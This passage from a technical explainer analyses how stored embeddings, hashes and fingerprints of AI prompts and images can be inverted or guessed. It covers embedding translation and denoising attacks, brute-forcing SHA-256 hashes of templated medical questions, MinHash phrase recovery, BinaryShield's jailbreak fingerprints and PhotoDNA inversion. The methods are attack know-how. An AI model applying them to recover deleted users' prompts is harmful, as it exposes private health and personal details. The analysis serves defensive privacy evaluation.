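- Translating a vector there and back should return the original, so F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x.
- Two vectors should be as similar after translation as before, so F₁(x)·F₁(y) ≈ x·y.

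The method works if the two encoders arrange texts in nearly the same pattern, much as you could match two unlabelled maps of the same country by the positions of the towns.

Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million 64-token passages per encoder from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries and Wikipedia answers. They then tested how often a translated vector was closer to its correct counterpart than to any of 8,191 others. For encoders built on different base models, this happened in 82% to 100% of cases on text similar to the training data, but in only 1% to 60% of cases on hospital records.

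The researchers used the translated vectors to infer facts about the texts. For the same pairs of encoders, they picked a correct topic from a list of 19 for 24% to 37% of tweets, about as well as someone with the right encoder could. They also guessed ten diseases for each hospital record from a list of 2,673. At least one guess was right for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% with the right encoder.

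They also ran ZSInvert on translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For some pairs of encoders, a judge model rated the output as revealing information about as many as 80% of the emails. The standard was loose. For example, the output for one email to "John" about trades was a fragment about future transactions and "John G".

The attack works much better with more stolen vectors. For one pair of encoders, the translator found the right match 1% of the time when it trained on 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million. The hospital test was easier than a real theft in one respect, because the translator had trained on a million general passages embedded by the "unknown" encoder, while a thief with only hospital vectors would have to train on those.

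### Recovering the subject without the words

These attacks usually recover the subject of a text, but recovering its exact wording mostly requires the stronger attacker that vec2text assumes. Recovering only the subject can harm privacy almost as much. Suppose ZSInvert turned the prompt about the sister into "Relative refuses bipolar medication and mentions suicide". The two texts share almost no words, so the ROUGE-L score would be close to zero, but the reader would still know what the family was going through.

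Overlap scores are more useful when the harm depends on an exact string, such as a password or account number, because a paraphrase won't contain it.

### What each protection costs

A defence can look strong until the attacker trains on protected embeddings, so the table shows whether the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. The figures come from Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Seputis and colleagues, and *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025). Usefulness means search quality or the accuracy of a classifier that takes the embeddings as input.

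| Protection | Attack adapted? | Recovery without → with protection | Usefulness without → with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | No | BLEU 0.63 → 0.13 | Search little affected |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | Yes, with a denoiser | BLEU 0.63 → 0.49 | Search little affected |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.05 | Yes, new alignment | ROUGE-L 0.38 → 0.21 | Accuracy 74.5% → 49.5% |
| Differentially private noise, ε = 1 to 12 | Yes, new alignment | ROUGE-L 0.38 → 0.11–0.13 | Disputed |
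| Rounding to 8 bits | No | BLEU 0.59 → 0.19 | Search unchanged |
| Secret reordering of the numbers | Yes, new alignment | ROUGE-L 0.38 → 0.34 | Accuracy 74.5% → 72% |
| Secret linear transformation | Yes, new alignment | ROUGE-L 0.38 → 0.32 | Accuracy 74.5% → 64.5% |
| TextCrafter's learned noise | No | Exact match 32–84% → about 0 | Accuracy 86–98.5% → 74.5–79% |

In all the rows with a new alignment, ALGEN attacks text-embedding-ada-002 on a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier chooses between three answers, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. The accuracy figures come from only 200 test items, so a difference of 5 or 6 points could easily be due to chance.

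### Gaussian noise

The simplest protection adds small random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to each number in the embedding. Seputis and colleagues confirmed that a σ of about 0.01 largely defeats vec2text while search still works. But their attack model had been trained only on embeddings without noise.

Wang and colleagues found that simply retraining vec2text on noisy embeddings helped little, raising BLEU from 0.13 to 0.19. Vec2text improves a guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the stolen one, and if the encoder adds noise to every embedding, both are noisy. As the guess improves, the real difference between them shrinks until the noise is larger than it.

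They therefore put a denoiser in front of the attack, a small network that estimates the clean embedding from the noisy one. Training a denoiser normally requires clean examples, which their attacker doesn't have. They got round this with a formula from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

Here y is the noisy embedding, h(y) is the denoiser's estimate and d is the number of dimensions. The term div h(y) measures how strongly the estimate reacts to small changes in y. Averaged over the noise, the expression equals the squared distance between the estimate and the clean embedding, so the attacker can minimise that distance without seeing the clean embedding. They need to know σ, but can measure it to within about 1% by sending the same text ten times.

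With the denoiser, the attack on GTR-base reached 78% of its noise-free BLEU score. On a set of toxic prompts released by Anthropic, token F1 was 0.89 with or without noise, and BLEU fell only from 0.81 to 0.72 when noise was added. Varying the noise level also added little protection. An attack trained at σ = 0.01 still reached a BLEU of 0.40 on ordinary search text at σ = 0.02.

More noise stops the recovery but also makes the embeddings much less useful. At σ = 0.05, ALGEN still scored 0.21, while the classifier lost at least half of its advantage over guessing.

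### Noise with a privacy guarantee

Differentially private noise added to embeddings usually gives a weaker guarantee than standard differential privacy. It limits the change in an attacker's odds between two texts to a factor of e^(ε × distance), where distance is measured between the two texts' embeddings, so it mainly stops an attacker from telling a text apart from similar ones.

Two of the studies conclude that this protection fails, but neither result supports that well. Chen and colleagues tested ε from 1 to 12 and emphasise that ALGEN kept more than a quarter of its ROUGE-L score. That left ALGEN at 0.11 to 0.13, and random embeddings scored 0.12 in the same experiment, so the attack recovered essentially nothing.

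Kim and colleagues recovered text through such noise, with a ROUGE-L of 0.23 compared with 0.26 for unprotected medical texts. They gave ε per dimension, though, so a value of 1 across 1,536 dimensions makes a total of 1,536, which is too high for the mathematical guarantee to be meaningful. Even their strongest privacy setting had a total ε of 384, and its ROUGE-L was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for an embedding overwhelmed by random noise.

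A meaningful ε requires a lot of noise because embeddings have many dimensions. The Laplace noise in these tests has an average length of d/ε, where d is the number of dimensions. For 1,536 dimensions and ε = 12, the noise is about 128 times as long as an embedding of length 1. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report almost no loss of accuracy at ε = 12, which is hard to believe with that much noise. Tang and colleagues used a different kind of noise at ε = 4 and found that accuracy fell from 86–98.5% to 52.5–63%, which seems more realistic.

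### Rounding and shorter vectors

Rounding each 32-bit number in an embedding to 8 bits cuts storage by three quarters and leaves search almost unchanged. Seputis and colleagues found that it also reduced vec2text's BLEU on all five datasets they tried. BLEU fell from 0.59 to 0.19 on a collection of arguments, but only from 0.36 to 0.27 on short Quora questions.

They didn't retrain the attack on rounded embeddings, and an attacker who did would probably regain much of the lost performance. No number in an embedding of length 1 can be larger than 1, so rounding to 8 bits moves each number by less than 0.004, well below the Gaussian noise that Wang and colleagues overcame. The attack probably scored low because its model had never been trained on rounded embeddings, not because rounding had removed the information.

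Keeping fewer numbers has a similar problem. An embedding cut to 256 numbers of 8 bits each still has 2,048 bits, roughly ten times the information in the prompt about the sister. It would have to be much shorter before its size alone prevented recovery, and by then it would work more like a hash. An earlier replication of vec2text varied the size of embeddings, but Seputis and colleagues point out that it used only one dataset, so its findings may not carry over to other text.

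*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) merges every four tokens into one vector and adds noise. It reports that a zero-shot attack with access to the encoder recovered no meaningful wording, and it presents the method as a stronger defence than storing one vector per text. But the zero-shot attack ZSInvert also recovered almost no exact wording from noisy single vectors, so the test provides little evidence about how the method would hold up against a trained attack.

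### Secret rotations

A provider could multiply every embedding by the same secret rotation matrix. Search would work exactly as before, because rotation doesn't change the angle between any two vectors, but an attack model trained on the original embeddings would fail. A simple version is to reorder the numbers in every embedding in the same secret way. When Tang and colleagues tested this against a vec2text model that hadn't been adapted to it, the exact-match rate fell to zero.

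Rotating the embeddings barely slows an attacker who has some pairs. If the attacker calculates W from rotated embeddings, W includes the reverse rotation, so they never need to find R. This is why Chen and colleagues measured only a small drop, from 0.38 to 0.34, for reordered embeddings.

A rotation protects embeddings better against an attacker without pairs, but perhaps not for long. Vec2vec relies on the similarities between vectors, which a rotation preserves, so it should in principle work just as well on rotated embeddings. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations, which include rotations. A secret rotation would then protect a small set of stolen embeddings better than a large one.

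### Learned defences

Ordinary noise alters an embedding equally in every direction, including those that matter for its intended use. Tang and colleagues instead trained a network to choose the noise for each embedding. The network's reward rises when the altered embedding stays close to the original, when a separate classifier gives it a lower probability of containing personal information, and when it moves towards the centre of a chosen cluster, where it is harder to single out.

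At settings where both methods almost eliminated exact recovery, classifiers were 74.5% to 79% accurate with TextCrafter, compared with 63% to 73% with Gaussian noise. TextCrafter still lowered accuracy by 11.5 to 23 points relative to no protection.

Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't use the defence network, so the figures in the table apply to an attacker who hasn't adapted to the defence. An attacker who could submit texts and get protected embeddings back could train on the pairs, as Wang and colleagues did with Gaussian noise. TextCrafter's noise isn't Gaussian, so Wang and colleagues' denoiser might not work on it without changes.

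### Embeddings from an internal safety classifier

Suppose a provider stores an embedding of each flagged prompt, using an encoder it never offers to customers. A thief who copies the vectors but can't access the encoder can't use vec2text, Zero2Text or ZSInvert, which all query it. Vec2vec might still reveal the prompts' subjects if the thief took tens of thousands of vectors. But if each stolen row also contains a label such as "self-harm", the thief already knows the subject.

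Keeping the encoder private helps less if the thief can match some vectors to their texts. Someone with an ordinary account could send a thousand prompts likely to be flagged, then find them in the stolen table by account number and time. A thief could also match prompts from a developer's own logs this way. Those pairs would be enough for ALGEN, without access to the encoder. The provider could prevent this matching by storing embeddings without account numbers or exact times, but then it couldn't use them to track repeat offenders.

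An insider who can run the encoder has everything that vec2text needs. They can easily generate millions of text-embedding pairs, train on whatever noise or rounding the provider uses, and undo a secret rotation without seeing the matrix. They can also confirm a guess without an attack model, by embedding the suspected sentence and checking whether the stored vector is close. This check still works under any noise that lets the safety team find similar prompts.

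A secret rotation could restrain an insider if a separate service held the rotation matrix and the insider couldn't call that service. Restricting who may run the encoder and logging each use would probably protect stored embeddings from staff better than any change to the embeddings.

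## Hashes and fingerprints of text

SHA-256 is a public standard that runs on any computer, whereas a provider can keep an encoder private. Someone who obtains an ordinary SHA-256 hash of a deleted prompt can therefore test guesses at the prompt without an account, a trained model or the provider's help.

### What a cryptographic hash guarantees

SHA-256 turns an input x of any length into a 256-bit digest H(x). Its main guarantee is preimage resistance, meaning that nobody knows a way to find an input that produces a given digest much faster than trying inputs until one matches. If the input could be anything, that takes about 2^256 attempts.

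Preimage resistance doesn't help when the input comes from a short list of plausible prompts, because an attacker can hash them all.

### Guessing a templated medical question

Suppose a clinic's software sends questions in a fixed form, such as "Can Adeyemi, Ruth, born 14/03/1962, take lithium?", and the provider deletes each question but keeps its SHA-256 hash. An attacker who knows the form only has to fill in the name and date. With 10,000 surnames, 1,000 first names and the 36,525 days in a century, the number of candidates is

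10,000 × 1,000 × 36,525 ≈ 3.7 × 10^11

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card from 2025, computes about 26.8 billion SHA-256 hashes a second in Hashcat, a password-recovery program. At that rate, hashing the whole list would take about 14 seconds. If the attacker also had to guess the drug from a list of 1,000, the search would take just under four hours.

The attacker doesn't need a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* describes a comparison by the security company Specops, in which the RTX 5090 beat two far more expensive AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. A longer template would add little protection, because the attacker would still have only about 38 bits to guess. SHA-256 processes text in blocks of 64 bytes, so a template of a few hundred characters would make each guess take several times as long to hash.

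The prompt about the sister is much safer. Even at 80 bits, the low end of its estimate, one card would need about 1.4 million years for the search. That estimate assumes the searcher is a stranger. But a relative who remembers most of the sentence could have a program try a billion variations of its wording and punctuation in a fraction of a second.

### Salts, slow hashes and keys

| Protection | What it stops | Who can still check a guess |
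|---|---|---|
| Plain SHA-256 | Working backwards from the digest | Anyone with the hash |
| Random salt for each record | Testing a guess against every record at once | Anyone with the hash and its salt |
| Deliberately slow hash | Searches through very long lists | Anyone with the hash, if the list is short |
| Secret key | Guessing by a thief who has only the hashes | Anyone who has the key or can use the system that holds it |
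| New key each period | Matching records from different periods | Anyone with the right period's key |
| Destroyed key | Computing any further hashes | Nobody, if no copy of the key survives |

A salt is a random value r that the system puts in front of the text x before hashing it. The system stores both r and H(r ‖ x), where ‖ means "followed by". Without salts, one 14-second pass through the clinic list tests every stored hash. With a million separately salted records, the attacker has to repeat the pass for each one, which takes one card about 158 days. Salting doesn't slow an attacker who targets a single patient, because the salt is stored beside the hash.

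Salts work better for passwords than for prompts. When someone logs in, the system uses the salt stored for that account. To check whether a prompt has appeared before, a provider would have to hash it with every stored salt.

A slow hash makes each guess take longer. *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a Hashcat forum post from a user with two RTX 5090 cards, reports speeds of about 9,900 guesses a second for bcrypt, a slow hash, with 1,024 rounds. If that is the speed of each card, one card would need about 14 months to get through the clinic list. This is an obstacle, but an attacker with a few hundred cards would finish in a day or two. An attacker who already knows the patient's name and has only the drug to guess would finish almost at once.

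A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. The standard method, HMAC, hashes twice:

HMAC(K, x) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ x))

K₁ and K₂ both come from the key K. The second hash fixes a weakness in the simpler H(K ‖ x): someone who has that value can compute the hash of some longer texts without knowing the key. With a random 256-bit key, a thief who has only the hashes can't test any guess at the text, however few the possibilities.

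The provider itself can still test guesses, and a court could order it to. The provider could restrict its staff by keeping the key in a separate device that computes hashes on request, logs each use and limits the speed. Testing the clinic list at 1,000 requests a second would take more than 11 years. The device would still get through a short list quickly, so the log is as important as the speed limit.

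If the key changes regularly, a stolen key exposes only one period's records. The same prompt also has unrelated hashes in different periods, which prevents long-term tracking. A provider that counts repeated prompts over seven days could change its key weekly, hash each new prompt under both the current and previous keys, and then destroy the older key. If it archives old keys instead, anyone who gets into the archive can still check guesses about prompts from any period.

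Once every copy of a key is gone, including backups, nobody can compute the hash of a guessed prompt, not even the provider. The stored hashes still reveal which prompts were identical, because identical prompts have identical hashes under the same key. Someone who sent a prompt and can find its row by account and time could identify everyone else who sent exactly the same text. To prevent that, the provider has to delete the hashes too.

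### Hashes in prompt caches

Anthropic accurately describes its cache records as "hashed representations of prompts", but whether someone could guess the prompts from them depends on what the hash covers, whether it uses a key and how long Anthropic keeps it.

According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, each cache entry has a cumulative hash of everything from the start of the request to a chosen point. By default, the entry expires after five minutes without use, but customers can pay to extend this to an hour. Anthropic never matches entries between organisations. On its newest models, it doesn't cache anything shorter than 512 tokens.

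A prompt can meet the minimum length and still be easy to guess. Suppose the counselling app sends 600 tokens of standing instructions, followed by the sentence about the sister. With automatic caching, the hash covers both. If it is unkeyed, an attacker who knows the instructions only has to guess the sentence. Later hashes also cover the model's replies, which are long and hard to predict, so the opening message is the easiest to guess.

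In practice these hashes are a minor risk. They stay in the server's memory, so an attacker would have to read them within minutes. An attacker with that access could also read the key-value cache, from which researchers have rebuilt prompts almost word for word.

Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* describes the optional feature that keeps hashes for longer. It compares a request with the previous one and reports whether the model, the standing instructions, the tools or an earlier message changed. Because the feature can tell these parts apart, its stored fingerprint presumably has separate hashes for them. An attacker might then be able to test a guess at one part without knowing the others, and could use the token counts to rule out guesses of the wrong length.

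The fingerprint stored by Anthropic's cache diagnostics tool expires after an unspecified "short period". Because the tool stores this fingerprint, Anthropic classes it as "Yes (qualified)" for zero data retention (ZDR). Customers who handle patient data under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, can use prompt caching but not cache diagnostics. OpenAI has a similar tool, which also needs a stored record that can expire.

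Some customers use Anthropic's models through Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *prompt caching*, in a version that covers Claude models up to the 4.5 generation, classifies cache hashes as "Service Data" rather than "Customer Data", so Google's extra protections for customer data don't apply to them. A prompt's hash can therefore have weaker contractual protection than the prompt, even though the hash of a templated question may reveal just as much.

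### Lists of known bad prompts

A provider could also hash incoming prompts to compare them with a list of known attacks, as antivirus programs do with malicious files. Providers document this kind of matching for images but not for text. An exact hash would work poorly for text, since attackers can avoid a match by changing one comma.

If a record showed that a user's prompt matched entry 4,071 on a list, anyone with the list could look up the entry and read exactly what the user typed.

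### Fingerprints that survive rewording

To recognise a reworded attack, a system needs fingerprints that stay similar when texts are similar. The best-known ones are SimHash and MinHash.

SimHash gives each word a fixed list of pseudo-random numbers, one for each bit of the fingerprint. It adds up the lists for all the words in a text and keeps only the signs, so that bit j is

z_j = 1 if Σ η_{w,j} > 0, and 0 otherwise

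where η_{w,j} is the jth number for word w. Changing one word changes each sum only a little, so most signs stay the same.

Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, showed how to work backwards from a SimHash. Their target was FLoC, a proposal from Google, since abandoned, for grouping web users by the sites they visited without revealing the sites. The attacker starts with a list of plausible sites and looks for a selection that gives the right signs. If x_d is 1 when site d is in the selection and 0 when it isn't, the selection has to satisfy one inequality for each bit:

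(2z_j − 1) · Σ η_{d,j} x_d ≥ 0

Standard optimisation software can solve these inequalities when the hash has few bits. Starting from plausible histories of 32 entries, the attack found a match 95% of the time for 10-bit hashes, 34% for 20 bits and 11% for 25 bits.

Many browsing histories share the same short hash, so a matching history may not be the real one. To make the matches more realistic, Turati and colleagues trained a model on other people's histories. In tests that used film ratings as a stand-in for browsing data, they could then recover at least a tenth of the history for 30% of users. Longer hashes make it harder to find any match, but they also carry more information about the input. The same method should work on prompts, with words in place of sites.

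MinHash splits a text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. It hashes every shingle and keeps the smallest value, then repeats this with many different hash functions. For any one function, the chance that two texts have the same smallest value is the Jaccard index of their sets of shingles, so the share of matching values estimates how much the texts overlap.

Each value in a MinHash is the hash of a real phrase from the text, so MinHash is easy to attack. The sentence about the sister has 20 words and therefore 18 three-word shingles. A fingerprint of 128 values would almost certainly include hashes of all 18. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 1.25 × 10^14 possible three-word phrases, and an RTX 5090 could hash them all in about 80 minutes, even if the system used SHA-256. Doing this for all 128 hash functions would take about a week. The attacker could then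 reassemble the sentence from the overlapping phrases ("has stopped taking", "stopped taking her", "taking her lithium").

This is a calculation, not a published attack on prompts. It assumes that the functions are public and that the system stores values of roughly 64 bits, long enough to rule out chance matches. A secret key would prevent the attack. If the "anonymized shingles" that Google creates for some Gemini models are unkeyed hashes of short phrases, anyone who obtained them could probably work out most of the phrases.

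### How BinaryShield works

Embeddings recognise paraphrases better than SimHash or MinHash because they represent meaning, and a system can shorten them by rounding each number to one bit. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) proposed such a fingerprint in *BinaryShield* for companies like their employer, Microsoft, that run several AI services and can't legally pass users' prompts between them. If one service detects a prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions), it can send the fingerprint to the others, which check their own records for similar prompts.

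The service makes the fingerprint in four steps.

1. A redaction tool replaces names, account numbers and other identifying details with placeholders such as [PERSON].
2. An encoder computes an embedding of the redacted text.
3. The system replaces each number in the embedding with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
4. The system flips some of the bits at random. It keeps each bit with probability p = e^α / (e^α + 1), where a smaller α means more noise.

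In most tests α was 2, so the system flipped about 92 of the 768 bits (12%). A receiving service counts the bits that differ between two fingerprints (the Hamming distance) and treats a small count as a match.

Gill and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o reword a public collection of jailbreak prompts. When GPT-4o replaced up to ten words with synonyms, BinaryShield and SimHash both did almost perfectly. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94 and SimHash 0.77, where 1 means no missed or false matches.

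They also hid the prompts among up to 100,000 entries, most of them ordinary chatbot conversations, and searched for each attack using a reworded version of it.

| Search of 100,000 entries | BinaryShield | Full embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Right prompt ranked first | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Right prompt in the top five | 92.9% | 96.5% |
| Time for 968 searches | 0.38 seconds | 14.5 seconds |

This is a good result for security teams, though all the prompts were in English and a language model wrote the variations. To search its past traffic, each service has to keep fingerprints of ordinary users' harmless prompts as well as suspicious ones. Gill and colleagues calculate that a company with 100 million queries a day across ten services would need 111 gigabytes per service to keep a rolling 30-day window. Storing that much puts little pressure on a service to delete the fingerprints.

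### Does BinaryShield's privacy argument hold?

Gill and colleagues argue that rounding to signs discards most of the embedding and that the random flips make reconstruction "practically impossible". They acknowledge that they didn't test reconstruction attacks.

Redaction is the strongest part of the argument, because nobody can recover a name from a fingerprint of text that didn't include it. But the redaction tool would probably leave the sentence about the sister unchanged, because it contains no names, dates or account numbers. Gill and colleagues note that the tool can also miss identifying details.

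The random flips give a formal differential privacy guarantee, but a very weak one. Each bit has α = 2, which adds up to 1,536 across 768 bits. Even for two prompts whose fingerprints would differ in only five bits before the noise, the combined ε is 10, which is almost no protection. A much smaller α doesn't solve the problem, because at α = 0.1 the total is still 77 and the search never ranked the right prompt first.

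The flips don't remove enough information to hide a short text either. A bit that flips 12% of the time can still carry about 0.47 bits of information, so the fingerprint can carry up to about 360 bits, more than the sentence about the sister contains. The real figure is lower because the signs are partly correlated.

An employee at any of the receiving services can easily confirm a guess about a sentence. The services use the same encoder and redaction tool, so the employee can compute the suspected sentence's fingerprint without the random flips. If the guess is right, the computed fingerprint will differ from the stored one in about 92 bits, give or take 9. Gill and colleagues found that unrelated random fingerprints differ in about 384 bits, give or take 14. These results are too far apart to confuse, though a close paraphrase could look similar to the exact text.

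The services report how many matches they find. An employee could therefore send out the fingerprint of "my sister has stopped taking her lithium" and learn whether a user of another service had written something similar, without seeing that service's fingerprints.

It is less clear whether an attacker could reconstruct a prompt without a guess. *Embedding Inference Attack* found that every reconstruction method it reviewed needs either the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, and BinaryShield's design gives the receiving services the encoder. Unlike the attacker Wang and colleagues studied, who had no clean embeddings to train on, a receiving service can compute the clean fingerprint of any text, add its own flips and train on as many examples as it likes. It can also compare the stored fingerprint with the clean fingerprints of its guesses.

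However, BinaryShield distorts the embedding far more than the noise that Wang and colleagues overcame. Their noisy embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the originals for GTR-base. If an embedding's numbers roughly follow a bell curve, a BinaryShield fingerprint at α = 2 has a similarity of about 0.6. ALGEN still recovered some wording in a test with stronger noise (σ = 0.05), which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.45. An attack on BinaryShield would therefore probably recover the subject and some phrases but rarely the whole text.

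An earlier experiment seems to offer only weak support for Gill and colleagues. Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, 2024) compressed embeddings by replacing each piece with the number of the closest entry in a codebook of 256 entries. When they retrained vec2text on the result, its exact-match rate fell from 43% to zero, while search worked as well as before. But they seem to have given the attack model the code numbers themselves, which are arbitrary labels. An attacker with the codebook could first turn the codes back into approximate embeddings.

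BinaryShield is also vulnerable to the broader inferences that Morris and colleagues warned about, such as which area of medicine a clinical note concerns, because it is designed to match texts by meaning. Someone with a stored fingerprint could compare it with those of a few hundred sample sentences on topics such as self-harm, pregnancy and debt, and see which were closest.

Applying a secret rotation to each embedding before taking the signs would keep outsiders from doing any of this, provided the rotation is complicated enough. Zhuang and colleagues suggested a secret transformation for embeddings and tested it by multiplying every number by −2.6, which reduced vec2text's exact matches to zero. But an attacker could undo that by rescaling each embedding to its usual length and trying both signs.

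Even a strong secret wouldn't restrict the services that receive the fingerprints, since they need the secret to compare them. Those services would have to log every search and limit how many each person can make.

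## Perceptual hashes of images

Providers document little hash matching for text, but they openly use hashes to find known illegal images. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, between January and June 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, or 84%. A classifier that looks for uncatalogued abuse images produced 2,018, and 193 concerned other matters, such as grooming. Anthropic doesn't account for the remaining 254.

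Anthropic doesn't name the hash function it uses. Microsoft's *How we use Technology to detect harmful content* lists PhotoDNA and MD5, an old cryptographic hash, for its consumer services and for images that people upload to search the web.

If the person worried about their sister had attached a photo of her, the provider would have hashed it too and could keep the hash after deleting the photo.

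### From picture to hash

A perceptual hash function shrinks an image, measures some of its features and reduces the measurements to bits or small whole numbers. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training AI models, uses one of the simplest, pHash, to find duplicates.

1. The function converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine detail.
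3. It keeps the 64 numbers that describe the broadest patterns.
4. It replaces each number c_i with one bit: h_i = 1 if c_i is above the median of the 64, and 0 otherwise.

Perceptual hashes drop fine detail, so a compressed or resized copy keeps nearly the same hash. Meta based PDQ on pHash, but a PDQ hash has 256 bits instead of 64.

Microsoft has never published the PhotoDNA algorithm, though a working copy leaked in 2021. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the likely steps. The function converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 × 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks. In each block it adds up the increases and decreases in brightness separately, from left to right and from top to bottom. This gives four numbers per block and 144 in all, each between 0 and 255.

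NeuralHash uses a neural network for the measuring step. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac for *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. The network takes a colour picture of 360 × 360 pixels and outputs a vector z of 128 numbers. Apple trained it to give similar vectors to altered copies of a picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. NeuralHash then multiplies z by a fixed matrix B and keeps only the signs of the 96 results, much as SimHash does for text.

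| | PDQ | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by | Meta, 2019 | Microsoft, 2009 | Apple, 2021 |
| Measures | Broad patterns of light and dark | Edges in 36 blocks | Features that a neural network has learned |
| Hash | 256 bits | 144 numbers from 0 to 255 | 96 bits |
| Can outsiders run it? | Yes, Meta published it | Yes, from the leaked copy | Yes, from Apple devices |

### Matching by distance

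Two copies of the same picture often have slightly different hashes, so matching systems measure how far apart two hashes are. For PDQ, the distance is the number of bits that differ. For PhotoDNA, researchers usually take the Euclidean distance between the two lists of numbers a and b:

d = √( Σ (a_i − b_i)² )

The operator sets a threshold, and the system reports a match if d is at or below it. Steinebach knows of no official threshold for PhotoDNA, but researchers have suggested 150 to 175. At a distance of 150, the two hashes typically differ by about 12.5 at each of the 144 positions.

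A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. In *MONET*, pHash values up to 4 bits apart belonged to copies of the same image. At larger distances, matches began to include unrelated pictures with a similar layout.

### Is a hash reversible?

Microsoft has long said that a PhotoDNA hash cannot be turned back into an image. In July 2024, its page *Organizations, Businesses & Non-Profits* described a hash as "not reversible, and therefore cannot be used to recreate an image". In March 2026, its *PhotoDNA FAQ* still told customers that their hashed images "cannot be reverse engineered".

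*Inverting PhotoDNA* (Athalye, 2021) was the first to challenge this claim with a working attack. Athalye hashed many pictures with the leaked copy of PhotoDNA, then trained a neural network to reconstruct each picture from its hash. Given the hash of a new picture, the network produced a blurred 100 × 100 thumbnail in which rough faces and body shapes were recognisable.

In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to PDQ, NeuralHash and the simpler aHash, and reported partial recovery from all four hashes. Madden and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash protect privacy well enough in practice.

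| Study | Training pictures | How the researchers judged success | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye | Celebrity faces, everyday scenes, 100,000 Reddit pictures, and a mix of all three | By eye | Thumbnail-quality copies |
| Hawkes and colleagues | 1,000 celebrity faces | By eye, and by comparing hashes of the original and the copy | Hair, face shape and some background recovered |
| Madden and colleagues | Handwritten digits, celebrity faces, varied photos | Three measures of similarity between the pictures | Some success with digits and faces, none with varied photos |

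The three studies assumed nearly the same attacker, someone who has the hash, a working copy of the hash function and a collection of pictures similar to the missing one. They disagree mainly because they used different pictures and defined success differently.

### Hash or training data?

A 100 × 100 colour picture takes 240,000 bits uncompressed, about 200 times as many as a PhotoDNA hash. The network must therefore fill in much of the detail from what it learned in training. PhotoDNA also discards colour, so every colour in Athalye's copies is a guess. Steinebach asks whether such copies depend more on the hash or on the training data.

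Celebrity portraits make it hard to tell how much of a reconstruction comes from the hash, because nearly all of them show one face in the middle of the frame. A network that ignored the hash and drew an average face would already be roughly right. Athalye's network had this bias when it trained only on portraits, and tended to draw faces whatever the hash. Madden and colleagues consider this the flaw in Athalye's result, and write that Athalye used only celebrity faces. This is wrong, because Athalye also trained one network on everyday scenes, which could still reproduce a face, and another on a mix of images, which did well on several kinds of picture. But most of the published examples were hand-picked, and Athalye shows only five random ones, with no scores.

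Hawkes and colleagues do give scores, but their measure is weak. It is the share of bits that match between the hashes of the copy and the original. Two unrelated pictures match on about half their bits by chance, yet the paper treats a score of 50% as half of the picture's features recovered. Two portraits would usually score higher because they have the same layout, and the study includes no comparison with a generic face.

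The table below shows their average scores, measured with the PDQ hash, beside those of Madden and colleagues, who use SSIM. SSIM compares the structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Hash under attack | Nominal bits | SSIM, celebrity faces | SSIM, varied photos | Agreement with the original's PDQ hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 61% |
| PDQ | 256 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 55% |
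| NeuralHash | 96 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 53% |

The ranking is the same in every column, and the longest hash leaks the most. The PDQ row also suggests that the attack was poor. A faithful copy made from a PDQ hash would have a PDQ hash close to the original's, but on average the two differed in about 116 of 256 bits. The network had not used most of the information in the hash, so a better attack might recover more. Hawkes and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 pictures, for 86 hours, on a graphics card from 2015.

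The failure on varied photos in the study by Madden and colleagues is similarly limited as evidence. They trained each network for 50 rounds to minimise the average error per pixel, which encourages blurry images, and had to convert the varied photos to black and white to get meaningful results. An unsuccessful attack shows only what one network couldn't do, and Athalye had already produced better pictures from the same PhotoDNA hashes by using a larger and more varied training set.

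Madden and colleagues' conclusion about identity is better supported. They found that nobody could match a recovered face to the right celebrity, even in the best case. But no study has tested this properly, for example by asking people or a face-recognition system to pick the original from a line-up of similar faces. So far, the evidence supports saying that a recovered face is recognisable as a woman with long dark hair, but not that it is recognisable as a particular woman.

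### Newer attacks

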